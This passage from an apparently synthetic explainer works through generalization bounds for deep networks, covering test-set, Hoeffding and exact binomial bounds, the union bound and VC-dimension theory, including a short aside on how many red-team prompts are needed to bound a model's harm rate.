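# Test-set, VC-dimension and Rademacher bounds on the error of deep networks

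## What does a generalization bound promise?

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained machine-learning model's average error on new data. The limit depends only on what can be measured on data already in hand, and it has a stated probability of failure. Such bounds are part of statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began to develop in the 1960s. In 1984 Leslie Valiant added a framework called "probably approximately correct" learning, a name that fairly describes what these theorems guarantee. Interest revived with deep networks, which consist of many layers of simple functions and often have more adjustable numbers (parameters) than training examples. These models do well on new data, though the older theory gives no reason to expect it.

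Suppose a developer wants a program that labels photographs "cat" or "no cat". She collects 60,000 correctly labeled photographs and sets aside m = 10,000 of them for testing. Training adjusts the parameters of a deep network until it labels all of the other n = 50,000 correctly. She then freezes the parameters and runs the classifier on the test photographs, and it gets 500 of them wrong.

### True error, empirical error and the gap

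The developer cares about the *true error*, or risk, which is the average loss over the distribution from which new pictures will come. The loss is a penalty for each output, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the true error is the probability that the classifier gets a new picture wrong. Nobody can observe the true error, because that would require having the whole distribution.

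She can observe only an *empirical error*, the average loss on a particular sample. She has two of these, a training error of 0% and a test error of 5%. The *generalization gap* is the true error minus the training error. If the true error were 5.4%, the gap would be 5.4 percentage points, and the test error would be 0.4 percentage points too low.

The error on a small sample can be well below the true error. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, considers a rule that always predicts "no rain". It might be wrong on 38 days out of 100 while its true error is 50%. Langford also warns that "generalization error" is another name for the true error. Other writers use the phrase for the gap between the sample error and the true error, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

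To get from the empirical error to the true error, the theory must assume that the pictures are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Ten frames from a single burst of the same cat are far from independent. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and the strength of every result depends on it. Even his weather example satisfies it imperfectly, though he thinks it is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart.

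### One bound, read aloud

Here is a bound on the true error of the cat classifier, in a form that Langford gives for any classifier and any test set the developer did not use in choosing it:

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The *confidence parameter* δ is the probability that the bound fails, and the developer picks it in advance. With δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000, the square root is about 0.012. So with probability at least 95% over the draw of the 10,000 test pictures, this classifier's true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error. Since the test error was 5%, the upper bound on the true error is about 6.2%.

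Writers usually call the margin ε, here 0.012. In Valiant's phrase, ε corresponds to "approximately" and δ to "probably". One can also fix both and solve for the sample size. The chapter *Generalization in Classification* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning does this for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence and gets roughly 15,000 test examples. The margin grows slowly as the required confidence rises. If the developer wants a failure probability of one in a million instead of one in twenty, the margin on her 10,000 pictures grows only from 1.2 points to 2.6.

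The probability δ refers to the draw of the 10,000 test pictures. If a thousand developers received the same frozen classifier and each collected a fresh test set of 10,000 pictures from the same distribution, the true error would be the same for all of them, but their test errors would differ, and so would their ceilings. On average, at most 50 of them would draw a test set so easy that their ceiling fell below the true error. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, describe δ similarly for bounds computed on training data, where it covers the chance of an "unusual" training set.

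The chance of a mistake on the next photograph is the true error, which the bound puts at no more than 6.2%. The 95% applies to the draw of the data, so it is neither that chance nor, strictly, the probability that this particular ceiling is correct. Once the developer has drawn her pictures, the true error either is at most 6.2% or it isn't. To attach a probability to that, she would need a prior opinion about which error rates are plausible, and the theorem uses none. For this reason, Langford places all his results in classical statistics, where only the draw of the data is random.

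The bound also applies only to the average error over all photographs. If 4% of all photographs show cats at night, a classifier that fails on every one of them can still have a true error below 6.2%.

The bound also could not have guaranteed a small error before training. It was informative only because the classifier did well on the test set; if the classifier had failed on half the pictures, the same formula would have given a ceiling of 51%. Langford lists "Can learning occur for my problem?" among the questions this kind of theory cannot answer without extra assumptions. Valle-Pérez and Louis argue from the No Free Lunch theorem that nobody can guarantee a small true error in advance without an assumption about the data. That argument does not rule out guaranteeing a small *gap*, which is what most of the theory aims to do.

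### Distribution-free and complexity-free are different properties

Learning theorists call a bound *distribution-free* if it holds for any data distribution, provided the examples are drawn i.i.d. from it. The formula above is distribution-free, so the developer doesn't need to know what share of the world's photographs contain cats, or how many are blurred. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes a line of work on linear regression whose results lack this property. They estimate error fairly precisely by assuming roughly Gaussian data, but carry no guarantee for other kinds of data.

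The formula also contains only the test error, m and δ, and nothing else about the network. A model with a hundred parameters gets the same margin as one with a hundred billion, because the test pictures played no part in choosing the classifier.

A bound computed from the training pictures has to account for their role in choosing the network. Training could have returned any network of the chosen design, and the one it returned was fitted to these 50,000 pictures. The set of all predictors that a training procedure could have returned is its *hypothesis class*. A rich enough class includes predictors that amount to lookup tables. Dive into Deep Learning warns that a program that memorizes every training picture has a training error of zero but can do no better than guess on new ones. Bounds from training data therefore add a *complexity term*, which grows with some measure of how much freedom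 training had.

A bound can be distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every data distribution, and still depend heavily on the size of the class of classifiers. The oldest example is the bound based on the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The test-set bound is distribution-free and also doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the first property doesn't imply the second.

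| Bound | Valid for every distribution of i.i.d. data? | Has a complexity term? | Does that term depend on the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set | Yes | No | – |
| VC dimension | Yes | Yes | No, only on the hypothesis class |
| Rademacher complexity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PAC-Bayes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column follows the classification in Valle-Pérez and Louis. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best member of a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sample, so its value changes with the sample. A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a randomized predictor, which draws its parameters from a probability distribution each time it makes a prediction. The bound's complexity term measures how far training has moved that distribution from a "prior" that the developer fixed independently of the data. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density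 and Conditional Information Density* (2020) notes that data-dependent bounds are often tighter, and that loosening them recovers many data-independent bounds.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls VC theory distribution-free and the Rademacher quantity distribution-dependent, because it defines that quantity as an average over samples from the true distribution. The quantity's value therefore changes with the distribution, but the guarantee holds for every distribution, which is consistent with the table. Nagarajan uses a version computed from the actual training set, so the developer doesn't need to know the distribution.

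A distribution-free bound holds for any distribution, provided the sample and the new data both come from it. If the developer's 10,000 test pictures came from phones and her customers use the classifier on footage from wildlife cameras, the 6.2% ceiling applies only to phone pictures.

### Vacuous bounds

A bound on a classifier's error rate is *vacuous* if it is no better than the trivial bound of 100%, which holds for every classifier.

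A bound can easily be vacuous. Nagarajan gives a standard bound on the generalization gap that grows in proportion to √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters. If the cat classifier has ten million parameters, then p/n = 200 and the square root is about 14. Ignoring the constant in front, the bound puts the gap at no more than 1,400 percentage points, which is true but uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. The test set puts a 6.2% ceiling on the same classifier's error, and that is also true, barring an unlucky draw. The vacuity is therefore a defect of the bound, not evidence that the network is bad.

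Writers differ on when a bound counts as vacuous. Valle-Pérez and Louis set the threshold at an error of 100%. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing labels at random. With two equally common labels, such as "cat" and "no cat", random guessing has an error of 50%, so a bound of 70% is vacuous only under the second, stricter definition. With ten equally common labels, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the same bound is not vacuous under either definition. A bound is *tight* if it is close to the true error, and even a bound that is far from vacuous may not be tight enough to act on.

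### Explaining and certifying

Nagarajan gives three reasons for wanting a generalization bound: to explain why a network does well on new data, to predict how well it will do, and to get ideas for better training methods. Prediction with a guarantee that other people can rely on is called certification. Explanation and certification have different requirements, so a bound can succeed at one and fail at the other.

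The test-set bound is a clear example of a bound that certifies a classifier's error without explaining it. Langford presents it as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples, and a verifier then evaluates the classifier on them and computes the bound. The verifier never needs to understand the classifier. For the same reason, Nagarajan finds the bound hopeless as an explanation. It accounts for the classifier's success on new pictures by pointing to its success on the test pictures, which were also new to it. This leaves unexplained how training on 50,000 pictures produced a classifier that works on others. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, which rules out test data, but questions this rule later in the same thesis. Gastpar and colleagues likewise describe a held-out set as an after-the-fact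 measurement that offers little insight. They contrast it with bounds such as the VC bound, which they regard as a scientific theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave over a wide range of conditions.

Classical generalization theory explains a lot about simple models. Zhao credits it with showing why classes of low complexity are learnable and why the sample has to grow with the capacity of the class. Neither explanation requires a tight bound for any particular model, and the classical bounds are seldom tight.

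Researchers disagree about whether a numerically loose bound can explain generalization. Nagarajan would accept a ridiculously large bound if it changed as the real gap does, for example by shrinking with more training data and growing when someone corrupts the labels. Gastpar and colleagues hold that a bound has to be tight for networks with far more parameters than training examples before it can explain anything about them. Nagarajan's standard is easier to defend as science, since physicists also learn from models with wrong constants. But it is hard to apply consistently because someone has to decide which trends count, and Nagarajan concedes that explanatory power is "arguably subjective". For certification, the bound's value matters, because a safety case that needs an error below 8% cannot rely on a bound of 1,400%, even one that follows the right trends.

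Bounds computed from training data can also be meant for certification. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) trains randomized networks by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, then uses the bound to compute a "risk certificate" without holding back a test set. This is appealing because labels cost money, and any labelled picture reserved for testing could have been used to improve the classifier. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) compares the tightness of such certificates with that of test-set bounds.

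According to Dive into Deep Learning, guaranteeing before training that a deep network will generalize would require perhaps trillions of examples, on tasks where thousands turn out to be enough. Most practitioners therefore train without such a guarantee, using whatever has worked on similar problems, and certify the network afterwards on a test set.

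## Why can a bound from a test set ignore the size of the model?

The proof of a test-set bound is short and does not use the size of the network. Suppose the cat classifier is frozen after training and has an unknown true error p. The developer draws m test pictures that played no part in choosing the classifier and counts its mistakes on them.

### From coin flips to a margin

Under the i.i.d. assumption, the classifier gets each test picture wrong with probability p, whatever happened on the others. Langford therefore treats each picture as the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so the number of mistakes K on m pictures follows a binomial distribution.

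The developer's ceiling fails only if she happens to draw a test set so easy that the test error K/m falls short of p by the margin ε or more. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability of this:

P( K/m ≤ p − ε ) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

The proof in Langford's tutorial has four steps.

1. Let k = m(p − ε), the largest number of mistakes at which the ceiling would fail. For any λ > 0, K ≤ k exactly when e^(−λK) ≥ e^(−λk). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. So P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) · E[e^(−λK)], where E stands for the mean.
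2. The tosses are independent, so the mean splits into m identical factors: E[e^(−λK)] = (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))^m.
3. This holds for every λ, so we can pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Writing q for k/m, the result is e^(−m·KL(q‖p)), where KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two coins with biases q and p are.
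4. KL(q‖p) is never less than 2(p − q)², which here equals 2ε². Substituting it gives Hoeffding's inequality.

Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

The number of parameters could have entered the proof only in the first step, which treats the classifier as a coin. A network with ten million parameters gets pictures wrong in a complicated pattern, but the proof uses only p, the overall probability of an error. If the developer replaced her network with a three-parameter rule, p would probably change, but the proof would stay the same.

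The coin step does require her to choose the classifier without any influence from the test pictures, but it doesn't matter how she otherwise arrived at it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this freedom as "Anything goes on the training set".

With δ = 0.05, the margin shrinks from 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 test pictures to 0.55 points for 50,000. Nagarajan writes ln(2/δ) where Langford has ln(1/δ). The larger term is needed for a two-sided bound, which also limits how far the true error can lie below the test error. It raises the margin for 10,000 pictures from 1.2 points to 1.4. Hoeffding's inequality also covers penalties between 0 and 1, so the same margins apply if the developer scores some mistakes as half wrong.

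### How many test examples?

Solving for m instead gives the size of test set that a chosen margin requires, m = ln(1/δ) / 2ε². Rounded, the figures are:

| Margin ε | δ = 1 in 20 | δ = 1 in 1,000 | δ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 600 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 35,000 | 69,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 6.9 million |

Narrowing the margin takes far more test data than raising the confidence. Because m grows with 1/ε², a margin ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many pictures. But δ enters only through its logarithm, so a failure probability 50,000 times smaller needs a test set only 4.6 times as large. One exercise in Dive into Deep Learning is to estimate the true error to within 0.01 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, which takes about 380 million examples by the two-sided formula.

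Many people use a normal approximation instead. A single right-or-wrong outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which it reaches when the true error is 50%, so the standard deviation of the test error is at most 0.5/√m. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that 2,500 examples reduce this to one percentage point. With 10,000 examples, two standard deviations are at most one point, which gives roughly 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires 15,000 for the same margin. The figure of 10,000 relies on a theorem about the limit as m goes to infinity, so at any actual m it is an estimate and not a guarantee. The two figures are close enough that either can be used for planning.

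### The exact bound

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but gives a looser bound than necessary, especially for classifiers with low error. The developer's test error was 5% and her ceiling was 6.2%. If the true error were 6.2%, she would expect about 620 mistakes on 10,000 pictures, with a standard deviation of about 24. The chance of seeing 500 or fewer would be less than one in a million, although she asked only for a failure probability of one in twenty.

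The exact method, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. For each candidate value of the true error, it computes the probability of getting 500 or fewer mistakes and discards the candidate if that probability is below δ. The largest remaining candidate is the ceiling. The method can discard the actual true error only when the number of mistakes is unusually low, which happens with probability at most δ. Here the ceiling is about 5.4%, and its margin above the test error is less than a third as wide as Hoeffding's.

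| Mistakes on 10,000 pictures | Hoeffding ceiling | Exact ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1.32% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 2.22% | 1.18% |
| 500 | 6.22% | 5.37% |
| 5,000 | 51.22% | 50.83% |

*(δ = 0.05)*

Most of the gain comes from accounting for the variance. The number of heads varies much less for a coin with a 1% chance of heads than for a fair coin, but Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for the fair coin. Langford's weather rule, with 38 mistakes in 100 days, is closer to the fair coin, so it gains less. At 90% confidence, the square-root formula puts its true error between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%.

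Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because for a classifier whose true error isn't too small it fails almost exactly a fraction δ of the time. Statisticians more often describe the method as conservative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on evaluating large language models, notes that the interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at least as often as promised but is often wider than the alternatives. The two descriptions are compatible. Mistakes come in whole numbers, so the failure probability is usually a little below δ, but the difference is small on a test set of thousands.

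The usual alternative, the test error plus or minus two standard deviations, fails worst when the classifier makes few or no mistakes, which is when a developer would most like to use it. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the test set, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval contains only an error rate of zero, even though the test hasn't proved the classifier perfect. Langford compared the two methods on decision trees for a collection of standard datasets, and some of the two-standard-deviation intervals ran below 0% or above 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that this interval is erratic for proportions near 0 or 1, particularly in small samples. The exact bound is now easy to compute, so there is little reason to use anything else for an error rate.

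### No failures at all

With zero mistakes the exact bound is easy to work out by hand. A classifier with true error p gets m independent pictures right with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). Setting this equal to δ gives

true error ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is very nearly 3, so the upper bound on the true error is about 3/m, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. This margin shrinks as 1/m, while Hoeffding's shrinks only as 1/√m. If a network classifies 10,000 test pictures without a mistake, its true error is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

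Safety tests of AI systems often find few or no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, its harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. One harmful output would raise that bound to about 0.91%.

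Rare harms require far larger test sets. Kaur compares a model with a harm rate of 0.1% and one with half that rate. The safer model is only about 1.3 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean prompts. Ruling out one in a billion, the order of magnitude aviation uses for catastrophic failures per flight hour, requires three billion. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This seems right, and even somewhat generous to the benchmarks, since it treats the prompts as independent draws and people who write test prompts tend to write similar ones.

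### Why the proof fails on training data

The same formula does not work with the training error, even though the developer has 50,000 training pictures and only 10,000 test pictures. A lookup table that stores the label of every training picture has zero training error, however often it is wrong on new pictures.

Suppose half of all photographs show cats, and the developer writes a program that stores every training picture with its label. The program returns the stored label for any picture it has stored and answers "cat" for any other. Its training error is zero, but its true error is 50%, because new photographs practically never match a stored one exactly. Applied to the training error with n = 50,000, Hoeffding's formula would put the true error at no more than 0.55%, and the rule of three would put it at no more than 0.006%. Both bounds would be wrong for practically every training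 set she could have drawn, whereas a valid 95% bound is wrong for at most one sample in twenty.

The proof fails where it treats the program's result on each test picture as a coin flip. The coin should come up "wrong" half the time, but the developer built the program from those same pictures, so its chance of a mistake on each of them is zero.

Nagarajan explains why Hoeffding's inequality doesn't prevent this. For any particular classifier, call a sample *bad* if the error on it is far below the true error. The inequality guarantees that bad samples are rare for each classifier, but it doesn't identify them, and different classifiers can have different ones. For example, a bad sample for a table built from Monday's pictures would have to contain many of those pictures, and a fresh draw almost never does. A table built from Tuesday's pictures has different bad samples, including the set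 of Tuesday's pictures. Bad samples are rare for each table, but the sample used to build the table is always one of them.

The lookup table gets about 5,000 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, and the test-set bound on its error is about 51%. So the bound works for the table too, even though the table stores 50,000 pictures. Both the table and the cat network have zero training error, so the developer can't tell from training error alone which of the two she has.

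### Choosing the best of k models

A milder version of the same problem can arise on the test set. Suppose the developer trains 1,000 networks with different settings, freezes them all, runs them on the same 10,000 test pictures, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Although none of the networks learned from the test pictures, she used those pictures to choose among them.

For example, if all 1,000 classifiers guess independently at random, each has a true error of 50%, but the best of them will typically have a test error of about 48.4% by luck. Adding the usual 1.2 points gives a ceiling of 49.6%, which is below the true error. At least one of the 1,000 ceilings is almost certain to fall below 50%, and the developer has picked the classifier with the lowest ceiling.

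The remedy is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events may be related in any way, which is important here because all the networks face the same pictures. If the developer allows each of k networks a failure probability of δ/k, the probability that any of the k ceilings fails is at most δ. Whichever network she keeps, its ceiling is then covered. Replacing δ with δ/k in Hoeffding's formula gives

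true error ≤ test error + √( ln(k/δ) / 2m ).

With δ = 0.05, going from one network to k = 1,000 raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 9.9 and the margin on 10,000 pictures from 1.2 points to 2.2. The ceiling for the best of the random guessers is now 50.6%, which is correct. She would need about 33,000 test pictures to bring the margin back to 1.2 points. For a million networks, the margin with 10,000 pictures would be only 2.9 points. If the chosen network makes no mistakes on the test set, the ceiling is ln(k/δ)/m, which is about 0.1% for k = 1,000 and 0.03% for a single network.

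Without the correction, even a small k can void the guarantee. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of 20 classifiers, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score. Those chances add up to 100%, so the union bound gives no assurance that all 20 scores are sound.

The correction can also be too large. Langford points out that if all the classifiers were identical, the ordinary test-set bound would suffice, and a thousand slightly different networks may be close to that case. The correction can be too small if the developer looks at the test scores and then designs another network, because k is then smaller than the number of networks she might have tested.

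She doesn't have to divide δ equally, either. Before seeing the data, she can give a larger share to the classifiers she expects to do well. Langford does this for the weather rule, using 100 *training* days and setting aside a tenth of δ in advance for "no rain". With 38 mistakes as before, the exact interval widens from 30–47% to 26–51%. This bound is valid even though it comes from training data, and it is only a few points wider at each end because the rule was given a large share of δ in advance.

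Zhao proves the equal-shares version for training data. Here k is the number of classifiers that training could have returned, so it depends on the size of the model. If a network has ten million parameters and each is a 32-bit number, the hypothesis class has up to 2^320,000,000 members. The logarithm reduces that to about 222 million, but with n = 50,000 training pictures the margin is still about 4,700 percentage points. In the test-set bound, k is 1 whatever the size of the model, because the test pictures are used to evaluate only the classifier that training returned.

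### The price of held-out data

The 10,000 test pictures could have been used for training. Losing them probably matters little to a developer with 60,000 pictures, but the loss can be severe when data are scarce. Langford notes that for some natural combinations of problem and learning algorithm, training on the withheld examples too would have reduced the true error from 50% to zero. The developer can't avoid the loss by testing first and then retraining on all 60,000 pictures. The retrained network may well be better, but it is a different classifier, and the bound applies only to the one that was tested.

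Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, measured this trade-off for language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and compared the resulting bounds with PAC-Bayes bounds, which use all the data for both training and certification. When they held out very little, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter on all four datasets, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida, which has 792 examples. The held-out bound became tighter when they held out about 10% of the two smallest datasets (about 79 examples for Egida) and about 1% of a dataset of 29,000. On the largest dataset, with 300,000 examples, the two bounds stayed within three points of each other.

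Test-set bounds can be tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds even on small datasets, where the case against holding data out is strongest. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) compared the two in a simple, controlled setting with around 30 examples. PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with commonly used test-set bounds, but the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees. For neural networks, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

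Another drawback, according to Lamb and colleagues, is that held-out bounds offer little insight into which properties of a model go with good generalization. The developer also can't get a bound on the error until she has trained and tested the network.

The ceiling applies only to the average, so it doesn't settle whether the classifier is right about any particular photograph. The developer can, however, compute a ceiling for a group of photographs. If 4% of all pictures show cats at night, her test set contains about 400 of them, which she can use as a separate test set for that group. At δ = 0.05 the Hoeffding margin for the group is 6.1 points, five times as wide as for the whole set. If she wants ceilings for many such groups to hold at once, she has to widen the margins using the union bound, as she did for the 1,000 networks.

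## How does the VC dimension charge for complexity, and what does it say about deep networks?

A bound computed from training data has to hold for every network that training could have returned. For the cat classifier with 32-bit weights, the union bound's margin was already too large to be useful. If the weights are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible networks, and the union bound gives no limit on the error.

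Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by counting labelings instead of classifiers. Two networks that label every picture in a sample the same way have the same error on it, so they count as one for that sample. A sample of n pictures has at most 2^n labelings into "cat" and "no cat", however many networks there are, and many classes of classifiers can produce only a tiny fraction of these.

### Shattering

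The *growth function* Π(n) of a hypothesis class is the largest number of different labelings its members can produce on a set of n inputs. If they can produce all 2^n labelings of some set of n inputs, the class *shatters* that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Suppose each classifier is an interval on the number line, which labels a point "+" if the point lies inside the interval and "−" if it lies outside. On points at 1, 2 and 3, intervals can produce seven of the eight labelings:

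| Labels at 1, 2, 3 | An interval that produces them |
|---|---|
| − − − | 4 to 5 |
| + − − | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| − + − | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| − − + | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| + + − | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| − + + | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| + + + | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| + − + | none |

The last labeling is impossible for any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Intervals shatter any two points, so their VC dimension is 2. On 100 points they produce 5,051 labelings, out of about 10^30 possible.

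Now suppose each classifier is a straight line in the plane, with "+" on one side and "−" on the other. Given three points at the corners of a triangle, a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side. Since either side can be "+", this gives all eight labelings. For any four points, some labeling is impossible. If the points form a four-sided figure with no dents, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. The VC dimension is therefore 3.

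Lines cannot shatter three points that lie in a row, but this doesn't lower the dimension, since one shattered set of three is enough. As Zhao points out, a single shattered set of d points shows that the dimension is at least d, but showing that it is smaller requires proving that no set of d points can be shattered.

For flat boundaries in a space with D coordinates, the VC dimension is D + 1, which is also the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the formula for the boundary. The VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives the example of classifiers that use the sign of sin(ωt), where t is the input and ω is the only parameter. With a suitable ω, the wave can match any labeling of any number of suitably placed points, so this class has infinite VC dimension.

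### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

A class with a finite VC dimension d can't produce all the labelings of more than d inputs. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a much stronger limit:

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n, e is about 2.718, and the last step requires n ≥ d. Intervals reach the first limit. With d = 2 and n = 100, the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051.

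Mohri proves the lemma by induction, setting aside one of the n inputs. Some labelings of the other n − 1 inputs occur with only one label on that input, and others occur with both. The number of labelings of all n inputs is therefore the number of labelings of the n − 1 inputs, plus the number of those that occur with both labels.

By induction, the lemma bounds the first number using n − 1 inputs and dimension d. The labelings that occur with both labels of the last input can shatter at most d − 1 inputs, because if they shattered d, the whole class would shatter those d inputs and the last one, d + 1 in total. So the lemma bounds the second number using n − 1 inputs and dimension d − 1, and adding the two bounds gives the sum above.

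A growth function therefore either equals 2^n for every n or eventually grows no faster than a power of n. With VC dimension d = 10 and 200,000 inputs, the class can produce at most about 10^47 of the 2^200,000 possible labelings, a number with more than 60,000 digits.

### The ghost sample

Counting labelings of the training set isn't enough for a proof, because two networks can agree on every training picture and still have different true errors if they differ on other pictures. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore compared the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size, often called a ghost sample. The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* present the argument in three steps.

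1. Suppose some classifier's training error is more than ε away from its true error. Its error on the ghost sample will be within ε/2 of the true error at least half the time, and then the two sample errors differ by more than ε/2. So the probability of a gap above ε is at most twice the probability that the two sample errors differ by more than ε/2 for some classifier.
2. Pool the 2n examples and split them at random into a training half and a ghost half. Only the labelings of the pool matter now, and there are at most Π(2n) of them, so the union bound needs only Π(2n) terms.
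3. For a single labeling, the two halves can differ by more than ε/2 only if each is more than ε/4 away from the average of the pool. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for random splits puts the probability of this at no more than 2e^(−nε²/8).

Multiplying these together gives a failure probability of at most 4Π(2n)e^(−nε²/8). Setting this equal to δ, solving for ε and applying the Sauer–Shelah lemma to the 2n examples gives a standard form of the VC bound:

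generalization gap ≤ √( (8/n) · ( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound holds for every classifier in the class at once, a property called *uniform convergence*, so it covers whichever classifier training produces. The developer never has to collect the ghost sample.

If d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, then d ln(2en/d) is about 109 and ln(4/δ) is about 4.4, so the gap is at most √(8 × 113.4 / 100,000), or about 9.5 percentage points. With 100,000 test examples, Hoeffding's margin for a single fixed classifier is 0.4 points.

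| VC dimension d | Gap with n = 100,000 | Gap with n = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 26 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 71 points | 9.3 points |
| 10,000 | 179 points (vacuous) | 26 points |

*(δ = 0.05)*

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of n to d. The bound falls below 100 points only with at least about 44 examples per unit of VC dimension.

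Other proofs give better constants. A bound that Mohri derives differently lowers the 9.5 points to 4.9. Catoni's *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds* improves the constants by using a ghost sample of arbitrary size. The logarithm can also be removed. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the best possible bound of this type is a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). All of these bounds still depend on d/n.

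### Why the charge cannot be avoided

Any guarantee that holds for every distribution has to depend on d. Take a class with infinite VC dimension and a learner with n training examples. The class shatters some set of 2n inputs. Let every input in this set be equally likely, and choose each label by a coin flip. However the coins land, some classifier in the class labels every input correctly.

The training examples cover at most half of the inputs, and their labels don't help predict the labels of the rest. The learner will be wrong on half of the remaining inputs on average, so its average true error is at least 25%. Since this argument holds for every n, no number of examples is enough for all distributions. Finite VC dimension is therefore necessary for distribution-free learning. It is also sufficient, because the classifier with the lowest training error has a true error within twice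 the uniform gap of the lowest true error in the class.

The same idea gives a lower bound when d is finite. Mohri states that for any learning algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the true error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by more than √(d/(320n)). If the uniform gap were always much smaller than √(d/n), picking the classifier with the lowest training error would give a smaller excess error than this lower bound allows. So any bound that covers the whole class under every distribution must include a term of order √(d/n).

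When some classifier in the class makes no errors, the unavoidable error is smaller. Mohri's proof uses a distribution that puts most of the probability on one input and spreads the rest over d − 1 others, so that a typical sample misses at least half of these. The learner's error then exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with probability at least 1/100. This bound shrinks as 1/n, much faster than 1/√n.

The lower bounds establish the rate, but their constants are far from those in the upper bounds. By Mohri's lower bound, a learner needs at least about 31 examples per unit of VC dimension to guarantee an error within one percentage point of the best in the class. The standard VC bound gives that guarantee only with more than five million examples per unit.

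Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, derived the exact lower bound on the expected excess error. It is close to a constant times √(d/n), even when n is not much larger than d. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that matches the known lower bounds up to a universal constant. Together, these results settle the rate up to a constant factor, so a developer who wants a much smaller complexity term has to give up something, such as validity under every distribution.

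One reason to think she should is that the worst distribution in these proofs can differ for each n. Valle-Pérez and Louis, citing work by Bousquet and others, describe the VC bound as an envelope around the learning curves of individual distributions. The error on any one distribution, such as that of ordinary photographs, may fall along a very different curve.

### The VC dimension of a neural network

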